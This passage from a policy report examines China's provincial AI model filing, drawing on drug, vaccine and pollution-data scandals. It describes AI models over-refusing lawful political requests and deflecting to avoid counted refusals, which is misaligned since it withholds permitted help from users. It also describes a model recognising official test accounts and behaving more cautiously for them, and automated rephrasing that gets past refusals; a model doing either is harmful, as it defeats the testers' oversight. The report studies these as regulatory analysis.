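Some cases involved concealment. A company in Jilin province paid about 8 million yuan to, among others, officials of the commission that set drug standards, and in return received the confidential formulas and production methods that the provinces had submitted. It chose more than 100 injectable drugs from these files and bribed staff of the provincial drug bureau to issue approvals falsely dated before 1996, so that the drugs appeared to be old products. The national agency then converted the false approvals into national licenses, and the company ended up with licenses for more than 200 products it had done no research on.

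In Tirole's terms, the provincial supervisor gave the national principal a false report. The officials invented evidence, whereas his model only allows them to hide it. They could do this because the evidence was a dated document. The CAC could be deceived in the same way if it relies on provincial paperwork, but less easily if it questions the AI model again.

The procedure for new drugs was even closer to AI filing. A company applied to the provincial bureau, which reviewed the application first and sent the file to Beijing. The national agency then convened seven or eight experts, chosen at random from a pool of 591, to assess the clinical data. According to one of the experts, they met in a hotel, read the application and could not tell whether the data were real, because they never visited the company. Officials could also ignore an unfavorable opinion or ask someone else for a more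 favorable one. In 2004 the agency processed 10,009 applications, or more than 38 every working day.

The national reviewers were also corrupt. In 2007 a court sentenced Zheng to death for taking bribes worth more than 6.49 million yuan, and to seven years in prison for dereliction of duty, according to China Daily's *Former drug chief sentenced to death* (2007). CTV News' *China executes ex food and drug chief* reports that during his tenure the agency used falsified documents to approve six medicines that turned out to be fake, and that one antibiotic killed at least 10 people.

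A national reviewer who wants quick results and a higher rank may not welcome evidence that the first review has failed, although models of collusion usually assume that the principal wants to know the truth. Yang recounts that Gao Chun, a pharmaceutical researcher, visited the national drug authorities 35 times between 1995 and 2003 to report fraud, and complained in 1999 that the Hunan provincial bureau was shielding dishonest companies. The national agency did nothing and at one point threatened to detain him. Zheng reportedly wanted quick results so that the government would raise his agency's rank and his own.

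Drug factory certification is more like AI registration, because the provinces eventually made the decisions themselves. From 1999 to 2002 the national agency certified about 1,000 companies as following good manufacturing practice, a set of international rules on how to produce and document medicines. It then made certification compulsory by July 2004. In 2003, under pressure from companies and local governments, it handed the decisions to the provinces, which certified nearly 5,000 companies in about a year and sent the results to Beijing only for the record.

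Some of the increase came from the deadline, since certification had previously been voluntary. Companies also made real improvements, and those in one survey spent an average of 31 million yuan each on equipment and management. But Yang found that the provinces looked mainly at whether a company had the right machines and paperwork, and that some companies submitted months of invented production data. The provinces had not received adequate training or a common procedure. They also had strong reasons to help local companies, so the boom in certificates alone cannot show whether weak reviews resulted from lack of skill or favoritism.

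### Changsheng and its vaccine records

In July 2018, China's national drug regulator announced that Changchun Changsheng, then the country's second-largest maker of rabies vaccine, had falsified its production records. The provincial regulator in Jilin supervised the company's factory, and a national laboratory had to clear each batch of vaccine before sale. State Council investigators found that the company had departed from the approved production process since April 2014 and altered its records to hide this. Both levels of supervision missed the fraud for four years, until an insider's tip led to an unannounced inspection.

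Part of the explanation is that the company deceived its inspectors. The laboratory based its decisions partly on documents the company wrote, so the second check shared a weakness with the first. The system could have failed even if provincial officials knew nothing about the deception.

Local officials were slow to act on a different fault that they did know about. In November 2017, national tests found that about 250,000 doses of the company's vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus were too weak. The Jilin regulator did not announce a penalty, of 3.4 million yuan, until July 2018, days after the rabies case became public. The national regulator had published the test result, so the fault was not concealed from Beijing. Officials may have been protecting an important local company, or the investigation may have taken a long time. When China's leaders reviewed the affair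 that August, they blamed local governments and regulators for neglecting their duties and failing to notice the violations, which is a lesser accusation than collusion.

### Whether scale and thin staffing explain the failures

A rival explanation for these scandals is that China's regulators had far more to inspect than their staff could handle. The political scientist John Yasuda argued in *On Feeding the Masses* (2017) that the size of China's food system is the root of its safety failures. In *China's Policy Failures*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he compared food with aviation, where China's safety record improved dramatically. The aviation regulator ran pilot projects with help from Boeing, Airbus and the airlines. Chinese airlines are also local employers and sources of revenue, so if the desire to protect such companies always ruined safety regulation, aviation should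 have suffered too.

Tam and Yang (2013), in *Food Safety and the Development of Regulatory Institutions in China*, studied an earlier scandal over fake and substandard milk powder. They point to a gap in regulation between cities and the countryside, uncertainty created by repeated government reforms, and a conflict between food safety and employment. These explanations can reinforce one another, because a local government with few inspectors has to choose which companies to leave alone and may well choose large employers.

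Yang gives a large role in the drug scandals to the tiny staff in Beijing, but also to lobbying and bribery. By comparison, the US agency's drug center had more than 1,700 staff and approved 78 new drugs and 321 generic ones in 2002. Even honest officials in Beijing could not have checked 147,900 drugs in three months, but they could have refused to certify drugs they had not checked.

Central funding for food and drug regulation totaled about 2.85 billion yuan from 1998 to 2005 and 3.7 billion in 2006 and 2007 together, about five times as much per year. Approvals almost stopped, and companies withdrew 6,441 drug applications in the first half of 2007, or 22% of the total. This fits the view that the agency had lacked capacity, but money was not the only change, because the government had also replaced the agency's leadership and put Zheng on trial. The withdrawals suggest that many companies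 doubted their applications would pass a careful review, which is evidence of concealment by companies more than by provincial officials.

Local regulators can also be strict with important local companies. In 2007 a leukemia drug from Hualian, part of the Shanghai Pharmaceutical Group, seriously harmed nearly 200 patients. The parent company tried to present the injuries as side effects. Shanghai's drug bureau investigated with a national team and found that the factory had contaminated the drug. The bureau revoked Hualian's production license and all 119 of its drug approvals. The national agency accused Hualian's managers of systematically hiding violations. With national investigators present and the injuries public, the bureau had little to gain from helping the managers hide them.

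AI filing involves far fewer cases than drug approval did. At its recent pace, the CAC completes about 800 filings a year, compared with more than 10,000 drug applications in 2004. The CAC also handles applications that never succeed, and it does not publish its staffing, but the volume should be manageable for a national regulator. AI developers are more like airliner manufacturers than milk producers, in that they are relatively few and officials know who they are.

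If capacity for AI testing falls short, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of specialists, such as biologists, than a shortage of people to ask questions. Local offices could still struggle with the volume of registrations, because they handle the growing caseload alone.

### How to tell concealment from incapacity in AI testing

The clearest sign of concealment is a difference between what an office found and what it reported to Beijing. If provincial testers had to save every question and answer automatically, the CAC could check the records for unsafe answers missing from the report. If the records contain no unsafe answers but the CAC finds many when it asks similar questions, the provincial test was probably too short or too easy. The CAC could not use the records to detect an office that had agreed not to look for unsafe answers, except perhaps by noticing unusually short tests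 of certain companies.

The CAC could also retest models that a local office has passed and compare how often it finds faults in those from locally favored companies and those from other companies. Suppose 100 companies of each kind apply, and 20 models in each group are unsafe. An office that catches 70% of unsafe models and reports them all will pass six from each group. If it hides half of what it finds among the favored companies, it will pass 13 of their unsafe models. A CAC test that also catches 70% would then find about nine unsafe models from the favored companies and about four from the others. An honest but weak office that catches only 35% would pass 13 from each group, so the CAC would find about nine in both.

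This comparison could mislead, because large local companies may build more complicated models, whose faults even an honest office would miss more often. The CAC could allow for this by looking only at easy faults, such as a model answering a plainly extreme question, which any competent tester should notice in every company's model. A weak office will mostly miss difficult faults, while an office that protects a company may also pass over obvious ones.

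The timing of reports can also help distinguish concealment from lack of skill. Officials in Shijiazhuang waited more than five weeks, then reported to the province within about a day of the newspaper story. If an AI company tells a provincial office about a dangerous fault in a launched service, comparing the date of that message with the date of the office's report to the CAC would show how long the office took to pass it on. Several long delays that end just after a story spreads online would suggest concealment, while an office that lacked skill would more often learn of the fault from the story itself.

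Users can expose a politically embarrassing answer by sharing a screenshot, so a province is unlikely to hide that problem for long. Dangerous capabilities behind a filter are easier to hide, because usually only the company and the official testers can use the model with its filters off. If a provincial office conceals a fault, it is therefore more likely to be one of this kind, and the CAC would have to test the unfiltered model itself to find it.

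## Blame avoidance, and when it makes officials stricter

Concealment starts with a fault that someone already knows about, but officials can also protect themselves before anyone finds one, by working in a way that makes a later failure hard to blame on them. Researchers call this blame avoidance, which means acting to reduce the chance of being blamed for a failure, whether or not the failure becomes less likely. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which comes before a failure, from reactive blame avoidance, which comes after. The anticipatory kind matters more for AI approvals because it can change the test itself.

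### Four ways to avoid blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Chinese local officials answer to superiors rather than voters, but they face a similar imbalance if one scandal can end a career but many successes advance it only slowly.

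Weaver's list of strategies includes scapegoating, "passing the buck" and keeping an issue off the agenda. If no one asks testers to check for biological weapons risks, for example, nobody can blame them for missing one. Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), traced the same motive in how governments present themselves and organize their work. He also argued that blame avoidance can do some good by helping to establish who is responsible for what.

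An official who worries about approving an AI model can respond in four ways:

- Test the model harder.
- Refuse it, or delay the decision.
- Produce paperwork that shows the official followed the procedure.
- Pass the decision up to the CAC, or down to a contractor or the company.

Harder testing catches more unsafe models. Refusal and delay also keep unsafe models from the public, but they hold back safe ones too. Paperwork protects the official without improving the test. Passing the decision on does the same, unless the person who receives it examines the model properly. In the approval rule, testing lowers the chance of a traceable failure, while paperwork and passing the decision on lower the official's share of the blame.

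An example with invented numbers shows how the official's choice depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a failure that superiors can trace, and the official would bear half the blame. Approval is worth 1 to the official. A careful test subtracts 0.5 for time and trouble, but lowers the chance of failure to 3% because the company repairs the faults the test reveals. A thick file of signed forms subtracts 0.1 and lowers the official's share of the blame to a fifth. The table gives the value of each choice to the official.

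| Loss from taking all the blame | Approve without precautions | Add paperwork | Test carefully | Do both | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 60 | −2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | −4 | −1.1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |

When the loss is 20, the official does best with paperwork alone, because careful testing isn't worth the effort once the file exists. At 60, the file doesn't give enough protection, so the official also tests the model. At 100, even a well-tested model is too risky to sign off on, so the official refuses it.

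In this example, fear of blame therefore produces careful testing only when the loss is between about 36 and 67. If paperwork gave no protection, the official would start testing at a loss of about 14, but would also start refusing approval at about 33. A government that wants careful tests has to make paperwork less useful as an excuse without making the penalty so heavy that officials stop approving anything.

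### How blame moves between Beijing and local governments

Many observers see decentralization as a cause of pollution in China, although theories of decentralization predict that local governments will protect the environment well because they are closer to the people and the problems. Ran (2017), in *Understanding Blame Politics in China's Decentralized System of Environmental Governance*, used official documents and fieldwork to argue that this failure may result from central and local governments shifting blame to each other. The central government is better placed to shift blame because it dominates public discussion and Chinese citizens tend to trust higher levels of government more than lower ones.

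Ran described the result for local environmental bureaus in a 2020 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *The Mystery of China's Glorious Green Dreams*. Other agencies hand the bureaus the hardest parts of environmental policy. The bureaus have too little money or authority to carry them out, and the media blame them when they fail. Officials who cannot meet all their targets turn to paperwork. One told Ran that they had to meet the targets by any means, "which means we have to produce fake data."

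Ran suggests that the central government may have chosen a fragmented system because it obscures who is to blame. This is the least certain part of the argument, because a country as large as China has other reasons to leave enforcement to local governments, and a system can protect leaders even if they did not design it to. *From political incentive to blame avoidance* (Ran 2024) also notes that many scholars now describe environmental governance since 2012 as recentralized.

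AI filing gives Beijing less protection from blame than the system Ran described, because the CAC makes the final decision and a scandal over an approved model can implicate it directly. The provinces' role is also public. In 2024, Bit Wise found that provincial offices announced completed filings on their own WeChat accounts, and that the CAC compiled these announcements into a national list. If a model fails, each level can blame the other, because the province tested the model and Beijing approved it.

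### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004 the central government began setting annual ceilings on accidental deaths in each province, with separate ceilings for different kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotions. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the program in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017).

Fisman and Wang compared the deaths provinces reported in each category with the ceiling for that category. Accidents depend partly on luck, so even a well-run province should sometimes finish slightly above its ceiling. If a province expects 500 deaths and the deaths are independent, chance alone will typically move the total up or down by about 22. If the ceiling is close to the expected number, honest totals should fall just above it about as often as just below it. In every category, however, reported deaths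 bunched just below the ceiling and dropped sharply above it. Fisman and Wang read this as a sign that officials had manipulated the figures.

Officials close to the limit may also have prevented some deaths, perhaps by closing mines in December, which would create a similar pattern. But few officials can control accidents precisely enough to finish just under the limit.

The program may still have made people safer. Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. But those officials also had more reason to hide deaths, so part of the larger drop could reflect underreporting.

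Penalizing recorded failures thus encourages officials both to prevent failures and to keep them off the record. Officials are more likely to keep a failure off the record when they can easily hide or reclassify it. For example, if a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice, they can easily attribute the death to the illness.

### Factory closures that ignored compliance

In February 2015 China's environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong province, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production. Van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) describes how the authorities cut off electricity to an entire industrial park at midnight. They closed even factories that regulators had confirmed were obeying the law, and in the following weeks they ordered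 another 412 factories to reduce output.

The closures lasted for months, until a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift them. A senior local official later estimated that they had eliminated 60,000 jobs and caused defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. Fine-particle pollution fell by 25% between January and May. If this figure compares January with May, some of the drop was seasonal, because people in northern China burn less coal for heating in spring.

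Linyi was an extreme case of a common practice. Between 2010 and 2015, officials forced factories in 11 polluting industries to halt or cut production in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities. Van der Kamp found that these measures improved air quality more than conventional regulation did.

Van der Kamp explains the factory closures, which she calls "blunt force" regulation, by the central government's weak control over local officials. Inspectors from Beijing would struggle to check whether a city was enforcing emission limits correctly at hundreds of factories, but they can easily see whether the factories are running. Her chapter *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* argues that the closures are meant to frighten officials into obeying central orders more than to frighten polluters. Her earlier article, *Blunt force regulation and bureaucratic control* (2020), found that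 localities where officials complied less with orders faced more of these closures, which fits this explanation.

The obvious way for the mayor of Linyi to show that he had responded was to close factories, which did not require him to tell clean ones from dirty ones. This kind of strictness gives companies less reason to obey the rules, because a company that has paid for cleaner equipment closes along with its neighbors. Production and pollution often rose again after the campaigns ended.

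An AI tester under similar pressure could tell companies to block a whole subject. A superior can confirm in minutes that a chatbot refuses every question about a political event, whereas judging its answers takes knowledge and time. The national standard's limit on refusing legitimate questions discourages such blocking, but only on the subjects in its question bank.

### Officials who stopped acting

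Fear can also make officials do less of everything. After Xi Jinping launched his anti-corruption campaign in late 2012, provincial inspection teams made 2,905 visits to counties and cities between 2013 and 2017. The teams looked for corruption but also punished breaches of procedure, and many local officials routinely broke procedure to get their work done.

Proposing plots for auction is an important part of a local land bureau's work. In the month after an inspection, the area that a county's officials proposed fell by about 15%. Comparisons between counties with identical inspection histories suggest a drop of 25% to 40%, which lasted for months, although the median inspection took only 39 days. Arrests and suspicious land prices suggest that a fall in corruption explains very little of this. Many officials quoted the saying "Do less work, make fewer mistakes; do no work, make no mistakes."

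Shi, Wang and Zhu (2025) estimated in *Corruption, Land, and Housing* that the campaign also lowered land prices, by 29.5% of the average price. This drop is harder to interpret as evidence of fear, because honest officials might also have sold land at different prices.

Inspections also reduced officials' work on environmental regulation, which complicates the idea that fear makes officials stricter. An official who does nothing prevents construction if the job is to approve land use, but lets a factory keep polluting if the job is to enforce environmental rules.

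AI filing is closer to the land auction, because a company needs a decision before it can launch. A nervous official who does nothing holds back safe and unsafe models alike. Matt Sheehan, a researcher quoted by Bit Wise, wrote that regulators withheld official acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of which had completed filing. That share is weak evidence of delay, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have applied.

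After launch, doing nothing has the opposite effect, because an AI companion normally stays online if a provincial office is slow to follow up a complaint or check a safety report on it. The same fear of making a mistake could therefore make an office strict about new models and lax about those already in use.

### Visible and invisible failures

A politically offensive answer is easy to trace to the office that missed it, because any user can share a screenshot and superiors don't need an expert to see what went wrong. The answer may also become public within days of launch, while the official who approved the model is still in the same post.

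A dangerous capability is different in each of these respects. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack has every reason to hide it. The harm may occur in another country, or years later, after the official has moved on. Investigators also might not be able to show that the model made a difference.

In the earlier example, an official who would lose 100 refused the model. Suppose a dangerous capability would cause the same loss if superiors traced it to the approval, but they would trace only one failure in ten. The official then acts as if the loss were 10, and does best by requiring only paperwork. Harsher punishment would do little to change this unless investigators also became better at tracing the cause.

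Like the pollution evidence, blame avoidance therefore suggests that tests will be strict on politics but often only a formality on dangerous capabilities. Researchers have some evidence about the political part of this prediction because they can count how often models refuse to answer.

### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in ability or caution cannot explain all of it.

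These rates apply to questions chosen for their sensitivity. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which covered a broader range of subjects from July to September 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less often than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (3.9%). DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects sensitive in China.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four recent Chinese models and four American ones the same English requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. Versions of each request differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

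| Developer's country | Refusals, request about China | Refusals, request about a foreign democracy | Refusals, request about a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organizing people (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

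Yet the models also refused 41.7% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests, the three models that completed the task labeled 95% correctly, as posing no risk of mobilization. So the models refused much of the criticism even though they could distinguish it from organizing.

### Testers or companies' own caution

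American models, which go through no Chinese filing, show a milder version of the same pattern, so official testers may not fully explain these refusals. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the American models' refusal rate was about 23 percentage points higher for China than for a foreign democracy.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, found something similar in tests of ten commercial models, most of them American. According to the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping. One refusal came with the explanation that criticizing leaders could be "sensitive or illegal"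 in China.

Training data and general caution can evidently produce some of this behavior without a Chinese tester. Some refusals also have nonpolitical causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but that some apparent refusals came from models that did not recognize the person.

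In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models showed a gap of about 62 points between China and a foreign democracy. Subtracting the American models' gap leaves about 39 points for everything specific to Chinese developers, including official tests, the companies' anticipation of them and differences in training data. This estimate is rough because the two groups of models differ in other ways, and the gap was much smaller when they repeated the experiment in Chinese.

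Regulators influence companies directly. Pan and Xu note that during a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the authorities reported that companies such as 360 had improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu also point out that ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM has academic origins, which may also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

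Companies may go further than a tester asks because a forbidden answer can delay a launch or bring punishment, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a user. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong. An official is unlikely to have demanded that refusal, and a company filter set too broadly is a more likely cause.

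Differences between companies support the same conclusion. Baichuan, Baidu and Zhipu, the company behind ChatGLM, are all based in Beijing, so they apply to the same municipal cyberspace office. Their models refused 60%, 32% and 10% of Pan and Xu's questions, respectively. Even without ChatGLM, the refusal rates differ by almost a factor of two. Testing by the same office did not make the models equally cautious, though the versions Pan and Xu used may not be the ones that officials examined.

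Testers and companies can also reinforce each other's caution. A provincial office that wants to avoid blame can make the company responsible for its own question bank and keyword list. The company then carries the risk, so it blocks more than anyone asked it to. The testers are partly responsible for those refusals, even if they never requested them.

Companies may also be learning to avoid visible refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests were deflections, such as vague advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. Deflection would help a company that expects penalties both for forbidden answers and for too many refusals, as long as testers do not count deflections as refusals.

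Frequent refusals also don't mean that the controls are hard to defeat. In a separate set of questions about authoritarian politics, Liu and colleagues used an automated search to rephrase the requests that Chinese models had refused in English. The models then gave the requested help in 74.5% of cases. A control that blocks only obvious wordings is still enough to protect an official from embarrassing screenshots taken by casual users. The result is consistent with blame avoidance but doesn't prove it, because it may only reflect how hard it is to make any model robust.

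Comparing the same model shortly before and after its official test would better separate the two influences. If most of the refusals appeared only after the tester's feedback, the tester would be the main cause. If the model already refused almost everything when the company submitted it, the cause would be the company's own caution or its expectations of the test. Provincial offices could make this comparison because they see each version a company submits.

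### Changing only who signs

In a hypothetical provincial office, every model faces the same questions, staff and pass mark, and only who signs the approval changes. One model scores just above the pass mark, but the testers put the chance of a traceable failure at 10%. As before, approval is worth 1 to the provincial official, and taking all the blame is worth -20.

If the official signs alone and bears all the blame, the expected loss is 2, and the official holds the model back. If the CAC signs and the official bears a fifth of the blame, the expected loss is 0.4, and the official sends the model on. The official would then treat two models with identical test results differently because of who signs, which has nothing to do with safety.

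In practice the test would soon change. The local official who examines the model would know it best, but would bear little of the blame and so have less reason to look for hidden faults. The official who signs in Beijing would bear more of the blame but would not have been present at the test. That official would have to rely on the file, and might ask for more documents as protection.

The provincial tester could instead sign a record of the questions asked and the answers received, while the CAC signs the decision to approve. Superiors could then punish the tester for a false or careless record without blaming the tester for every later failure. This is the useful side of blame that Hood described, and it would give the tester less reason to refuse a model out of fear. The arrangement would work only if someone compared the records with the models. Otherwise, the signed record would be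 more paperwork that protects officials from blame.

The CAC could try a version of this experiment by randomly choosing which provincial cases must carry the name of the official who ran the test, then retesting the models it receives from both groups. If the named testers sent fewer models and those models had fewer faults, personal responsibility would have improved the screening. If they sent fewer models but faults were just as common, fear of blame would have slowed approvals without making them safer.

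## How central inspections and automatic monitoring change local testing

China's central government has often had to rely on evidence about city air, factory emissions and drug trials from the local officials or companies it wanted to check. The government responded by automating measurements, sending inspectors and re-checking evidence that local offices had already accepted. Some of these efforts worked better than others, and the differences help explain when central checks make local testing honest.

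### Suspicious gaps in city air data

In the 2000s, Chinese cities reported their own air quality to Beijing. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the city's air pollution index was below 100, and superiors graded the city's officials partly on the number of these days. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitors earned 20 points if more than 85% of the year's days were blue-sky days, and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about 0.1 points. Because a day with an index of 101 scored no better than a day of thick smog, the easiest way to gain points was to slightly lower the readings that were just above the cutoff.

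Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of this in confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001–2010. Nobody can control the air precisely, so the number of days at each pollution level should change smoothly. But in about half the cities, the number of days dropped abruptly just above the cut-off for PM10, the coarser measure of particles in the air. They found no such drop for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted.

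Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities in similar weather. Suspicious readings were more likely on days with little wind and good visibility. A city had more reason to cheat when there was no wind to disperse the pollution, and residents had little cause to doubt the figures on a clear day.

Ghanem and Zhang had no independent measurements, so they describe their evidence as suggestive. A city might also close factories on a polluted day to get below the cut-off, but they argue that this would make days cluster below it without causing a sharp break.

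Their test can detect only cheating near the cut-off. A city that lowered every reading by 30% would leave no gap there. A search for AI test scores clustered just above the 90% pass mark would have the same weakness, because a company that filled its question bank with easy questions might score 97% and go undetected.

### When readings went straight to Beijing

Between 2012 and November 2014, the central government connected cities' monitoring stations to a national network that receives their readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the exact day each city joined to measure how inaccurate the earlier figures had been, covering 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35% when a city joined and stayed higher afterwards.

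The air had not become dirtier. According to the study's working paper (2019), satellite measurements showed no change at the switch, and neither did the monitors at American consulates in five Chinese cities. The equipment for measuring PM10 also stayed the same. But local environmental bureaus no longer handled the readings before they reached Beijing. Under the old system, they could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. The new system raises an alert when readings from neighboring stations are inconsistent. It also requires 20 hours of data for a valid daily average instead of 12, but that change did not account for the jump.

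The 35% is a share of the average reading after the switch. Greenstone and colleagues also used satellite and weather data to reconstruct earlier pollution levels, and estimated that the true average had been 29% higher than the reported one.

Some cities joined before their deadline and might have chosen a season when falling pollution would hide the jump. In the 84 cities that joined on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms per cubic meter compared with 35 overall.

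Seventy-four cities had enough data to estimate the jump separately. It was statistically significant in 33 of them, or 45%, which is close to Ghanem and Zhang's figure of about half. Poorer and more polluted cities had understated their pollution more. The size of the jump had no clear connection with a city's rate of corruption convictions, and the personal characteristics of a city's leaders explained less than the characteristics of the city. This suggests that officials cheated mainly because their cities were under pressure, so replacing them would have helped less than taking away their control of the readings.

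Sending AI test records to the CAC in the same way would stop a provincial office from editing them, but it would not make the tester ask difficult questions. Unlike an air monitor, which measures whatever air reaches it, an AI test can find only the faults that someone thinks to look for.

### When the polluter runs the monitor

Automatic reporting also fails if someone can interfere with the instrument. In October 2016, police in Xi'an arrested five local environmental officials for sabotaging air-quality detectors, partly by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. In December, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) also describes a new industry of consultants specializing in falsifying emissions data.

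Coal-fired power stations had an even better opportunity to tamper, because they operated the monitors on their own chimneys. In July 2014, a new standard lowered the limit on sulfur dioxide in their emissions from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter. In "key regions," which were more polluted and densely populated, the new limit was 50.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements of sulfur dioxide. They had data from 256 plants in four provinces but used only 35 relatively isolated ones for the comparison, because most stood too close to other power stations for a satellite to tell them apart.

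| Isolated plants | Fall reported by the plants' monitors | Fall measured by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Outside key regions | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| In key regions | 51% | About zero |

The percentages are logarithmic approximations, which exaggerate large changes. The reported fall of 51%, for example, is really about 40%.

The satellite measured all the sulfur dioxide within 35 kilometers of a plant, including from other sources, so it should show a smaller fall than the plant's own monitor. The difference outside the key regions is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The result in the key regions is harder to explain without cheating. Isolated plants there had about 80% of local generating capacity, similar to isolated plants elsewhere, and reported a larger fall, but the satellite detected no fall.

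The sample is small, and Karplus and colleagues call for closer scrutiny of the data but do not claim to have proved fraud. Just after the change, monitors at plants in key regions recorded compliance with the new limit only about half of the time, so these plants were not simply reporting whatever the rules required. Still, the mismatch appeared where the limit was hardest to meet and plants therefore had the most reason to tamper.

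An AI company is in a similar position to the power stations because it operates the model that officials test. It could recognize an official test account and give it more cautious answers than it gives customers. The CAC could check for this by opening ordinary customer accounts and asking the same questions, but these accounts would reveal little about capabilities that filters hide.

The CAC can more easily check models that developers have released for download, because it can run them on its own computers without the developer's help. It would still have to confirm that the public service uses the same version. For a model that only the company holds, officials have no independent check comparable to satellite monitoring, and they need the company's cooperation to test the model without its filters.

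### Central supervision and month-long crackdowns

China's central government keeps a national list of polluting factories for special monitoring. *Does central supervision enhance local environmental enforcement?* (Zhang, Chen and Guo, 2018) compared firms on either side of the cut-off for the list and found that central supervision reduced their emissions of organic water pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD), by at least 26.8%. Local enforcement alone had evidently not achieved these cuts. However, the emissions data come from official statistics, so some of the fall could reflect changes in what firms reported.

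Inspection campaigns have more dramatic effects, but these do not last as long. In 2016 and 2017, central inspection teams spent about a month in each place they visited. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, found that sulfur dioxide at coal power plants in the targeted cities fell by 25% to 27% during the visit and rose again once it ended. Beijing had by then been receiving real-time air readings from these cities for more than a year, so better information alone was evidently not enough to keep the plants clean.

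Pollution rebounded sooner at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to the city, which suggests that the central government is not always the stricter regulator. Eaton and Kostka (2017) argue in *Under Central Protection* that Beijing shields its own large companies and that environmental officials lack the capacity to control them. Six central state-owned firms accounted for 62% of the 2,370 violations in their database. The CAC could have a similar conflict of interest over AI companies that national leaders consider important. A strict provincial office would then make little difference if Beijing wanted a company's model approved.

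Researchers disagree about whether the gains from inspections last. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the first round of central inspections had a lasting effect on city air, mainly on PM10 and sulfur dioxide. Karplus and Wu studied power stations, whereas Feng and colleagues studied the air of whole cities, which also contains pollution from many smaller sources. Both results could be correct, because if inspectors permanently closed some small factories, city air could stay cleaner even as pollution from the power stations rebounded. The rebound at the power stations is more relevant to AI approvals because it concerns organizations that continued to operate under the same local officials.

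Inspections can also affect places that inspectors have not reached. In *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System*, Zhou, Feng and Chen (2021) found that during the inspections, fine-particle pollution fell by 5.92% in nearby cities of the same province that were not under inspection. It did not change significantly in nearby cities in other provinces. Cleaner air drifting from the inspected city should have benefited both groups, so the difference suggests that officials in the same province feared being inspected next. Inspection results counted in officials' assessments, and Zhou and colleagues found that city leaders' promotion incentives, time in office and local ties influenced how a city responded.

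Surprise inspections can keep local officials following the rules for longer than announced ones, but only if penalties are high enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official gains 1 point by cutting corners for a month and loses 20 if caught. The official will follow the rules whenever the chance of getting caught that month is above 5%. If inspectors come for one month a year and the official knows which month, the official follows the rules only in that month. If they can come in any month without warning, the chance is one in 12, or about 8%, and the official follows the rules all year. But if the penalty is only 10 points, the chance would have to be above 10%, so 8% is too low to deter the official. An announced inspection would still get the official to follow the rules for one month, so it may be the better choice where penalties are weak.

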